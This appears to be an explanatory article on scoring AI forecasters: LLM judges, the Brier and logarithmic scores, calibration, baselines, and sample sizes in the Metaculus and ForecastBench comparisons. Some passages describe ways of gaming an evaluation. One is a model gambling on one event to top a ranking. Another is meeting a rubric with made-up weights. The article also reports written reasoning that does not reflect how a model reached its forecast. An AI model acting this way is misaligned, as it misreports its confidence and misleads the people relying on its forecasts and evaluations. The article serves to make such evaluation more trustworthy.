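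Given the same material before Real Madrid played the Saudi club Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made different forecasts. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning and a draw 20%, citing Madrid's new coach and uncertain line-up. Gemini cited the same problems but rated them minor compared with the gap in quality between the teams, and gave 79% and 13%. Both explanations were reasonable. The match ended 1–1, so GPT-4o scored better, but Madrid missed a penalty in stoppage time. If the penalty had gone in, Gemini would have scored better with the same reasoning.

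For 100 of the events, Yang and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on how each model chose sources, drew evidence from them, combined that evidence, treated uncertainty, and got from its reasoning to the final probabilities. The judge's instructions, printed in the appendix, do not mention the outcome.

| Model | Average reasoning rating | Brier score, all 1,367 events | Brier score, the 100 events |
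|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 | 0.173 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 | 0.196 |

The five models rank similarly on reasoning ratings and on accuracy across all events, with a rank correlation of 0.7. The main exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was second for reasoning but fourth for accuracy. This gap disappears on the 100 events that the ratings cover, where it was also second for accuracy and the rank correlation across the five models rises to 0.9. With so few models, a random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Across all 11 models and settings that the judge rated, however, the rank correlation with accuracy on the full set of events is nearly 0.9.

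This is the best evidence here in favour of judges who cannot see outcomes, but it concerns averages for whole models. Stronger models tend to write better explanations and make better forecasts, so average ratings can rank models correctly even if ratings are little help in deciding which of one model's forecasts to trust. The tournament showed the same contrast between forecasters and individual forecasts.

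The rating instructions also reward the appearance of rigour. For top marks, a model must state and justify numerical weights when combining evidence, and its final probabilities must follow mathematically from those weights. A model can meet much of this standard with made-up weights. Asking for the detailed reasoning had little effect on forecast accuracy. For ten of the 12 models and settings tested, the Brier score changed by less than 0.01 compared with the ordinary prompt.

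### Agreement between judges

Yang and colleagues checked the LLM judge against people, who rated 170 pieces of reasoning with the same instructions and without knowing which model had written them. The average difference was about 0.4 points, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's. Most models averaged between 3 and 4, so many ratings would have been within a point of each other even if the people and the LLM had disagreed about which reasoning was better. They will also agree if both reward explicit weights or length, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

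A second LLM judge may add even less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with simpler models that choose between permitted answers without writing text. On seven collections of essays, dialogues and other texts, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings. When one of the simpler models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. The paper counted disagreements with human ratings as errors, so some may be the human raters' mistakes, but a panel of such judges still provides fewer independent opinions than it has members.

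Human experts pose a different problem, because one expert can apply a consistent standard that another doesn't share. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experienced managers graded six models' answers to 413 business problems that had no outcome to check against. Each manager scored the answers, marked them against a checklist and ranked them. One manager's three methods ordered roughly 85% of pairs of answers the same way. Two managers agreed on only about 70% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

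### Research ideas before and after testing

Research ideas allow a more direct test, because reviewers can score an idea as a proposal and again after someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to do this. Each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed, on a scale from 1 to 10:

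| Score | Change for the LLM's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work was done, reviewers expected the LLM's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterward, the LLM's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. The LLM's lead had disappeared, but the final difference was too small to be significant, so the experiment doesn't show that its ideas were worse.

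The reviewers overrated the LLM's ideas but were nearly right about the effectiveness of the experts' ideas, so general optimism about untested ideas can't explain this. Reviewers may also apply stricter standards to finished work, but that would lower both groups' scores unless the LLM's ideas were especially hard to carry out well. The second scores are still opinions, but by then the reviewers had experimental results, while at the proposal stage they often had to speculate.

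In a more recent study, however, good presentation didn't seem to persuade reviewers that an idea would work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked six current models to write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with papers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts also reviewed a selection of both without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The success ratings were themselves predictions, so we don't know whether they were right. But in the wider comparison, the models rarely arrived at the concrete methods that researchers went on to use, which is consistent with the experts' doubts.

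A test that uses expert opinion as its answer key can't settle whether judges who cannot see the outcome reward plausible reasoning. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed would do at least as well about one time in 25, and the chance that at least one of several guessing models would do so is higher. Because the labels record opinions of the proposals rather than results, and given what Si and colleagues found, a low score is not enough to show that the models are wrong.

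### Does the explanation reflect how the model reached its forecast?

Grading a model's explanation is less useful if the explanation has little to do with how the model arrived at its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this with a small forecasting model by removing one news article at a time from the material it received. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did when the model answered the same prompt again. The 23% may be too high, because the comparison counted shared words and character sequences and could miss a short but important change.

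The same model was much more likely to cite false evidence that influenced its answer. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it in 81% of 489 questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article in only 2.5%. The model seldom rejected the false claim, but a reader could usually find the bad source in the explanation.

In a further experiment, a larger version of the model had to answer without reasoning first. On the main test set, 67% of its answers matched the ones it usually gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher when it reasoned first. So on many questions, the written reasoning supported an answer the model would have given anyway. That reasoning may still be a good argument, but a judge who finds a flaw in it may not have found a flaw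 in what produced the forecast.

Some systems do make the forecast depend on the text. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a separate model that forecasts series such as electricity demand. The language model writes its reasoning and ends with an instruction about when an event will affect the series, in which direction and how strongly. The forecasting model takes this as an input. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated strength with five versions from weakest to strongest, the forecasts moved in the expected direction 97% of the time, and the rank correlation between stated strengths and forecasts was 0.74. The system's average forecast error was about 6% lower than that of a version trained without written reasoning.

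Even so, an LLM judge had trouble connecting the reasoning to the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 1 to 5 how well each piece of reasoning supported the system's output, then swapped in an output from a different example and asked again. For questions about existing data, the average rating was 4.72 with the original output and 1.45 with the swapped one. For forecasts, it was 3.26 and 2.53. Some forecasts probably resemble one another, so a swapped forecast may sometimes have fit the reasoning. But reasoning can also support a wrong answer well. For questions about existing data, the judge gave the reasoning behind incorrect answers an average rating of 4.43.

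### When a rating is good enough

The worry that judges reward plausible reasoning is largely justified when they have to pick the best of several reasonable forecasts. The tournament ratings did not track accuracy above the bottom third, and reviewers of research ideas preferred proposals whose advantage disappeared in practice. In the later forecasting study, however, readers' ratings tracked accuracy across the whole range, so the problem is not the same for every set of questions and every rating method.

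Ratings are more useful for rejecting poor forecasts, and for comparing forecasters or models over many explanations. Checking ratings against past outcomes can probably improve them. The weights for the LLM-scored patterns were fitted this way and still worked on new people and questions ten years later. Neither forecasting dataset shows how well a current LLM judge would do if it chose its own weights and had to rank several forecasts by the same model. Until someone checks this against outcomes, a high rating for one forecast is weak evidence that it is accurate.

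## How is a forecast scored once the outcome is known?

The score of a forecast depends on the formula as much as on the outcome. American scientists argued about this in 1884, after J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his tornado forecasts. From March to May, Finley had declared conditions in 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the totals:

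| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported the percentage of his tornado forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6% overall (2,708 of 2,803). Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Gilbert proposed a measure that leaves out correct forecasts of no tornado and subtracts the hits expected by chance. Finley scored 0.216 out of 1 on it. The philosopher Charles Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (2.6%), for a score of 0.523. Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero on both measures.

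### Why honest probabilities get the best Brier score

The percentage of correct forecasts also ignores confidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. If they have to answer yes or no, both say yes and are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

To see why, let p be the true probability and f the forecast. The event happens with probability p, and the Brier score is then (1 − f)². Otherwise it is f². On average:

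Expected Brier score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is zero only if f equals p. For an event with a 60% probability, the first part is 0.24. The second part is 0 for Alice and 0.4², or 0.16, for Bob.

Forecasters don't know p, but the same algebra applies to their beliefs. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects the best score from forecasting 60%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and proper if an honest forecast does at least as well as any other. The percentage of correct calls is proper but not strictly proper, because Bob can exaggerate without lowering his score.

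Some natural-looking formulas aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, Alice's expected penalty would be 0.48 and Bob's 0.40, so forecasters would do best by rounding every probability to 0 or 100%.

In real life, nobody can separate the two parts of the expected score, because nobody knows p. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) estimate p by simulating a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. They pause a simulation, give a model a written report on its state, and ask what will happen. They then run the simulation from that point up to 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurs is a close estimate of p, so they can score the model on (f − p)² alone.

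### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty in bits, it is:

Logarithmic penalty = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

It is also strictly proper, but it treats confident errors very differently. This is what each rule charges for a forecast of an event that then fails to happen:

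| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 1.3 bits |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.3 bits |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 10.0 bits |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, raising a forecast from 99% to 100% barely increases the penalty for being wrong. Under the logarithmic score, a wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score in which a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 100. By the formula in Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a wrong forecast of 99% scores −564.

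The logarithmic score is also more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. Stating 5% for an event with a true probability of 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, as much as stating 54% for a 50% event. The expected logarithmic penalty is nearly eight times as large for the first error as for the second. The larger penalty seems right for an insurer, who would charge five times the fair price for cover if they relied on the 5% forecast.

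Lee and colleagues use a logarithmic measure for events with a probability of 5% or less. In the simulated city, such events happened in 1.5% of replays on average, while the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

### Why a calibrated forecaster can be useless

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits into three parts. The calculation starts by grouping forecasts that state the same probability. In the notation of Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*:

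Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the events in that group happened. It measures calibration, and despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each group and how often they happened overall. Higher is better. The word has nothing to do with resolving a question.
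- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events.

Suppose half of a large set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 10% chance. Three forecasters could score as follows:

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% for the likely events, 0% for the others | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
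| 90% for the likely events, 10% for the others | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half the events happen, but doesn't help a user tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster who says 100% or 0% is overconfident but much more useful. A user with enough past results could read each 100% as 90% and each 0% as 10%, and would then have the best forecasts in the table. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix reliability (calibration) but can't improve resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

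Finley's forecasts had the same fault. If his yes and no are read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado. But a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Replacing his yes and no with those two percentages lowers the score to 0.015, about 14% better than giving every district the average risk of 1.8%. This slightly overstates his skill, because the percentages come from the same forecasts that they correct. In December 1884, nearly 90 years before Murphy's split, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that is algebraically the same as this improvement and gave Finley 0.142.

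Few AI forecasts share exactly the same probability, so researchers usually sort them into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The calibration error is the gap in each bin between the average forecast and how often the events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Siegert notes that with bins, the three parts of the Brier score no longer add up exactly to the score. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score, not just the Brier score, can be split into such parts.

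Calibration matters most to people who act on the stated number. Yang and colleagues imagine a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is wrong 1% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but an investor who believes the forecasts will stake everything each time and eventually lose it all. A calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.17 would be safer to follow, because less certain forecasts would lead to smaller bets. The investor could also avoid the problem by checking the first forecaster's record and reading 100% as 99%. Reporting calibration alongside the Brier score, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does, helps users who can't make that correction themselves.

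### Choosing a baseline

A Brier score means little without a baseline. A score of 0.02 would be superb for close elections, but on Finley's tornadoes it is worse than giving the average risk every time. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score gives a perfect forecast 1 and the baseline 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Murphy showed that for skill scores based on the Brier score, this advantage shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

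A weak baseline makes forecasts look better. Siegert tested forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. Their skill was 36% against a baseline that used the overall record of past summers. Because temperatures were rising, a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature did better, and the forecasts' skill against it was 23%.

The choice of baseline made a bigger difference in Lee and colleagues' simulated epidemic. Of the 24 models that forecast the number of new infections without a vaccine, 19 beat a baseline taken from other simulated epidemics. Only seven beat the textbook equations for the spread of a disease when those were started from the figures in the report.

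In the strategy game, the baseline was the base rate, or how often similar events had happened in other games. Nine of the 24 models beat it on rare events, but none did on events of middling probability, where the average of (f − p)² was 0.074 for the base rate and 0.103 for the best model. The comparison favored the base rate, which drew on how other games had ended, while the models were given only one game up to its 60th turn. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the models may do better at higher settings.

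For real events, the price in a prediction market is usually a much harder baseline to beat. Kevin Murphy built a baseline without a language model, using market prices where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere. He compared it with three search-equipped AI systems from the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026 and a new system of his own. Only his own system was significantly better than the baseline overall.

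Scores are also directly comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. In Kevin Murphy's data, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. The ForecastBench leaderboard lets systems answer different sets of questions and subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the system's score on it. For a question from a prediction market, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price.

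### When good measures disagree

In the Prophet Arena test, Yang and colleagues scored models on Brier score, calibration error and betting returns. To calculate the returns, they simulated betting one dollar on every contract. They bet on yes if the model's probability was above the market price, and on no otherwise. An average return of 1 means the bets broke even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
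|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, though the difference was well within the margin of error. It still lost almost six cents on the dollar, a loss outside the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout was better calibrated than the market but had a much worse Brier score, so it must have been worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

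The Brier score measures how close a forecast is to the truth, while the return from betting on it depends on whether the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the market price. Yang and colleagues give the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event with a true probability of 60% happens. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90% (0.26 versus 0.33, where lower is better). However, the 45% forecast leads to a bet on no, which returns 80 cents per dollar on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on yes, which returns $1.20.

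The betting rule also makes small errors about unlikely events expensive. Suppose a contract costs two cents, the true probability is 1% and a model forecasts 3%. The error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but the rule puts the model's dollar on yes, which loses 50 cents on average. Errors like this may explain much of GPT-5's loss, although Yang and colleagues don't break the returns down by price.

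A trader who bets a dollar on every contract should choose a model by its returns. Most other users want to know how much to trust a stated probability, and the Brier score and calibration are better guides to that. Combining these measures into one number would hide the difference, so *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports accuracy, calibration and computing cost separately.

### Scoring a range of numbers

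Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as the number of infections next month. Lee and colleagues ask models for several percentiles. A 90th percentile of 500 means a 90% chance that the number will be 500 or lower. They score each percentile with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile it is:

- 0.9 × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast
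- 0.1 × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

If a forecast puts the 90th percentile at 500, the penalty is 90 points for an outcome of 600 and 10 points for an outcome of 400. Raising the forecast by one reduces the penalty by 0.9 points if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when a lower outcome is nine times as likely as a higher one, which is true at the 90th percentile. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90th percentile they believe. Other percentiles use different weights, such as 0.25 for higher outcomes and 0.75 for lower ones at the 25th percentile.

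The quantile loss, averaged over many percentiles, approximates the continuous ranked probability score. Gneiting and Raftery describe this score as the Brier score for the question "Will the number be at most x?", added up over every possible x. The score has the same units as the forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error. Researchers can therefore use it to compare a forecaster who gives a range with one who gives only a best guess.

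Percentiles can also be used to check whether forecasts are well calibrated. If they are, at most a quarter of outcomes should be above the forecast 75th percentile. When the models in the strategy game forecast 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes were above it. Lee and colleagues found the same failure in forecasts of past measles cases in the United States.

### Scoring short answers in words

Some questions have too many possible answers to list. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, ask questions such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one name and a probability q that it is right. Their score, for which higher is better, is:

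- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

This score is 1 minus the Brier score for several possible answers, assuming that the model gives every answer except its own a probability of zero. An answer with 0% confidence scores 0 whether or not it is right. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff, and the correct answer was India. An early version of the model said South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. A later version was also wrong, but with only 30% confidence, and scored −0.09.

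If the named answer has a true probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected score is p² − (q − p)². This score is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by naming the answer it thinks most likely and stating its real confidence.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it is wrong to assume a model gives zero probability to every answer it doesn't name. Suppose a model assigns one candidate a 40% chance and another 35%, names only the first, and the second wins. It scores −0.16, the same as a model that gave the first candidate 40% and the winner no chance. Asking for several names with probabilities would fix this, but they leave that to future work.

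The rule also needs a judge to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues used a language model for this and agreed with its decisions in over 95% of the cases they checked. They made judging easier by keeping only questions with a single short answer, usually one to three words.

### Why long written forecasts have no accepted formula

Chandak and colleagues leave out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. The rules above require a question fixed in advance and a number attached to the answer, and a three-page market outlook has neither. Its writer decides which claims to make and often uses phrases such as "could" or "a risk of", which don't correspond to any particular probability.

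A grader could split the text into separate claims and calculate the percentage that came true. But this brings back Finley's problem, because a writer could raise the percentage by adding safe claims, such as that the central bank will still exist next year. Asking for a probability with each claim wouldn't solve this, because a nearly certain claim made with 99% confidence almost always gets an excellent Brier score, so padding would still improve the average. The grader would have to weight the claims by importance, and two graders could reasonably choose different weights. They could also disagree about how much to deduct for an important event the text never mentioned.

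Claims in a long text also depend on one another. If a forecast says that a bank will fail because interest rates will rise, and the bank fails after rates fall, it got the outcome right but for the wrong reason. No proper scoring rule determines how much credit such a forecast should get.

One scoring method is to fix a checklist in advance. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 listed the less obvious risks and facts about each merger that researchers could have discovered within about a week of its announcement. It then graded reports on the merger by how much of the list they covered. A writer can't improve this grade by adding safe claims that aren't on the list. But the list excludes anything that became public later, so the grade measures how thorough a report was, not whether its predictions came true.

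Another solution is to have the writer also answer a fixed set of questions with probabilities. The Brier score then works as usual, but it applies only to those answers and not the text.

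## How many outcomes does it take to tell skill from luck?

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes hundreds of outcomes, and often thousands, because one outcome is only weak evidence about one forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The event was a third more likely under the first forecast than under the second, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favor the first by only 57% to 43%. This evidence adds up over many questions, so outcomes are much more useful for grading forecasters than for grading single forecasts.

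### A sample-size calculation

Suppose each event in a large set has a 50% chance of happening. Ruth forecasts 50% every time and Tom forecasts 60%. Ruth's Brier score is always 0.25. Tom's is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so he either beats Ruth by 0.09 or loses by 0.11. On average he loses by 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1, ten times as large.

On any single question, Tom is as likely to beat Ruth as to lose to her. After 100 questions, he is still ahead about 14% of the time.

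Researchers usually want a test that has only a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal forecasters, and an 80% chance (the power of the test) of finding a real one. The number of questions this takes is approximately:

Questions needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ average difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For Ruth and Tom the answer is (2.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)², or 784. The number rises quickly as Tom's error shrinks:

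| Tom's forecast | Average difference | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 196 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 784 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 52% | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 19,600 |

Halving the error cuts the average difference to a quarter of its size but the standard deviation only by half, so the test needs four times as many questions.

A calibration check would detect Tom's error sooner, after about 190 questions, because it only has to show that events he puts at 60% don't happen 60% of the time. But most forecasters give probabilities that are too high on some questions and too low on others, and those errors can cancel out in a calibration check.

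### Why questions are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that the result of one question tells us nothing about the result of another. In practice, one election can decide dozens of questions about tariffs, court appointments and student loans. A standard correction for questions that come in groups is:

Effective number = number of questions ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

If Ruth and Tom's 784 questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the questions provide only as much information as 280 independent ones.

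Comparisons between models can also depend on one another. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries. But *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's report on the tournament, cautions that the comparisons used the same questions. One surprising event could have helped several of the higher settings at once.

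### Winning by betting on one event

Correlated questions also let a forecaster top a ranking by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model forecasting political and economic events of 2025 from September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, but a forecaster who wants to come first should pick one and answer every question as if that result were certain.

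Suppose there are 100 questions, each with a 90% chance of a yes if the Republican wins and 10% if the Democrat wins, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who assumes a Republican victory says 90% throughout, for an expected score of 0.09 if the Republican wins and 0.73 if the Democrat does. The average, 0.41, is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler still has about a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster. If several models gamble and they don't all pick the same side, one of them will probably top the ranking whoever wins, with 100 good forecasts that all depend on one lucky guess about the election.

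The Brier score doesn't prevent this kind of gambling, because it gives honest forecasts the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of first place. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. A model can also gamble without planning to, by being overconfident about the election. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models were gambling, because the models' answers to related questions were often inconsistent.

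The proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to change, so that the election is still uncertain in only one of the periods. Otherwise, the same correct guess about the election would improve a forecaster's score in every period.

Metaculus partly guards against mistaking luck for skill. It picks the ten bots for its comparison with professionals by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, then compares the two sides on the remaining questions. A bot that was lucky on the first set will tend to score worse on the second. But both sets cover the same months, so one lucky guess about a big event could still raise a bot's scores on both.

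### Allowing for difficulty

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the noise. Suppose every event has a 90% chance of happening, Ruth says 90% and Tom says 80%. Ruth's expected score is again better by 0.01. If they answer the same questions, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.06 and the test needs about 280 questions. If they answer separate sets, the standard deviation is 0.30 and each of them needs about 7,000. Shared questions reduce the noise because an event that unexpectedly fails to happen worsens both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. Real questions also differ in difficulty, which makes separate sets noisier still.

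Forecasters often can't answer the same questions, because new models appear after old questions have resolved. Researchers then have to estimate how hard each question was. Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. *An IRT forecasting model* estimates each forecaster's skill together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates good forecasters from poor ones. In a geopolitical tournament, its skill estimates from the first three years predicted Brier scores in the fourth year better than rival measures did.

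ForecastBench scores forecasts on prediction-market questions relative to the market price. This adjustment did well in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

The adjustment isn't perfect. Dominus found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions makes whoever answers it look better than they are. Correcting for this changed the score of the superforecasters on ForecastBench by only 0.0006.

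Comparing published scores from different dates can cause a larger error. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to an index on which 100 is perfect, and the conversion depends on how hard the current pool of questions is. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Comparing a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore have underrated the model.

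### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournaments are the most direct test of AI against expert forecasters, because both sides answer the same questions. In spring 2026 there were 99 of them, on subjects such as petrol prices, company filings and global temperatures. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts into one and scored each question as follows:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

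Both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. The averages since 2024, from the spring report and from Wilson, are:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
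| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

The professionals led every time, and three of the leads were statistically significant. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it 41%. A score of −0.26 would mean the bots typically gave it 49.9%.

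The bots' improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 was about four times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The further improvement by summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. A true gap of 0.26 points would hardly matter to anyone using the forecasts, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 38,000 questions if scores varied as they did in spring.

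The average scores from the spring don't show a clear winner, but the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, the professionals would have won that many less than 1% of the time. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Professionals still lead the individual rankings, though by less than before. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison, especially for bots that answered fewer questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had the fifth-highest average among the leading forecasters in spring, but it answered only 71 questions, and the 95% interval for its average ran from 11 to 35 points. Metaculus ranks by total score partly to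 avoid rewarding a short lucky run.

The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. The results therefore compare two ways of producing forecasts, and don't show how well people would do in the same time as the bots.

### Superforecasters and AI on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing people with 17 language models on 200 questions in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the best model (p < 0.001), and leading models such as GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median member of the public.

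Those models are now out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 by October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute extrapolated the trend and projected that the best model would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

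For its July 2026 claim of parity, the Forecasting Research Institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy.

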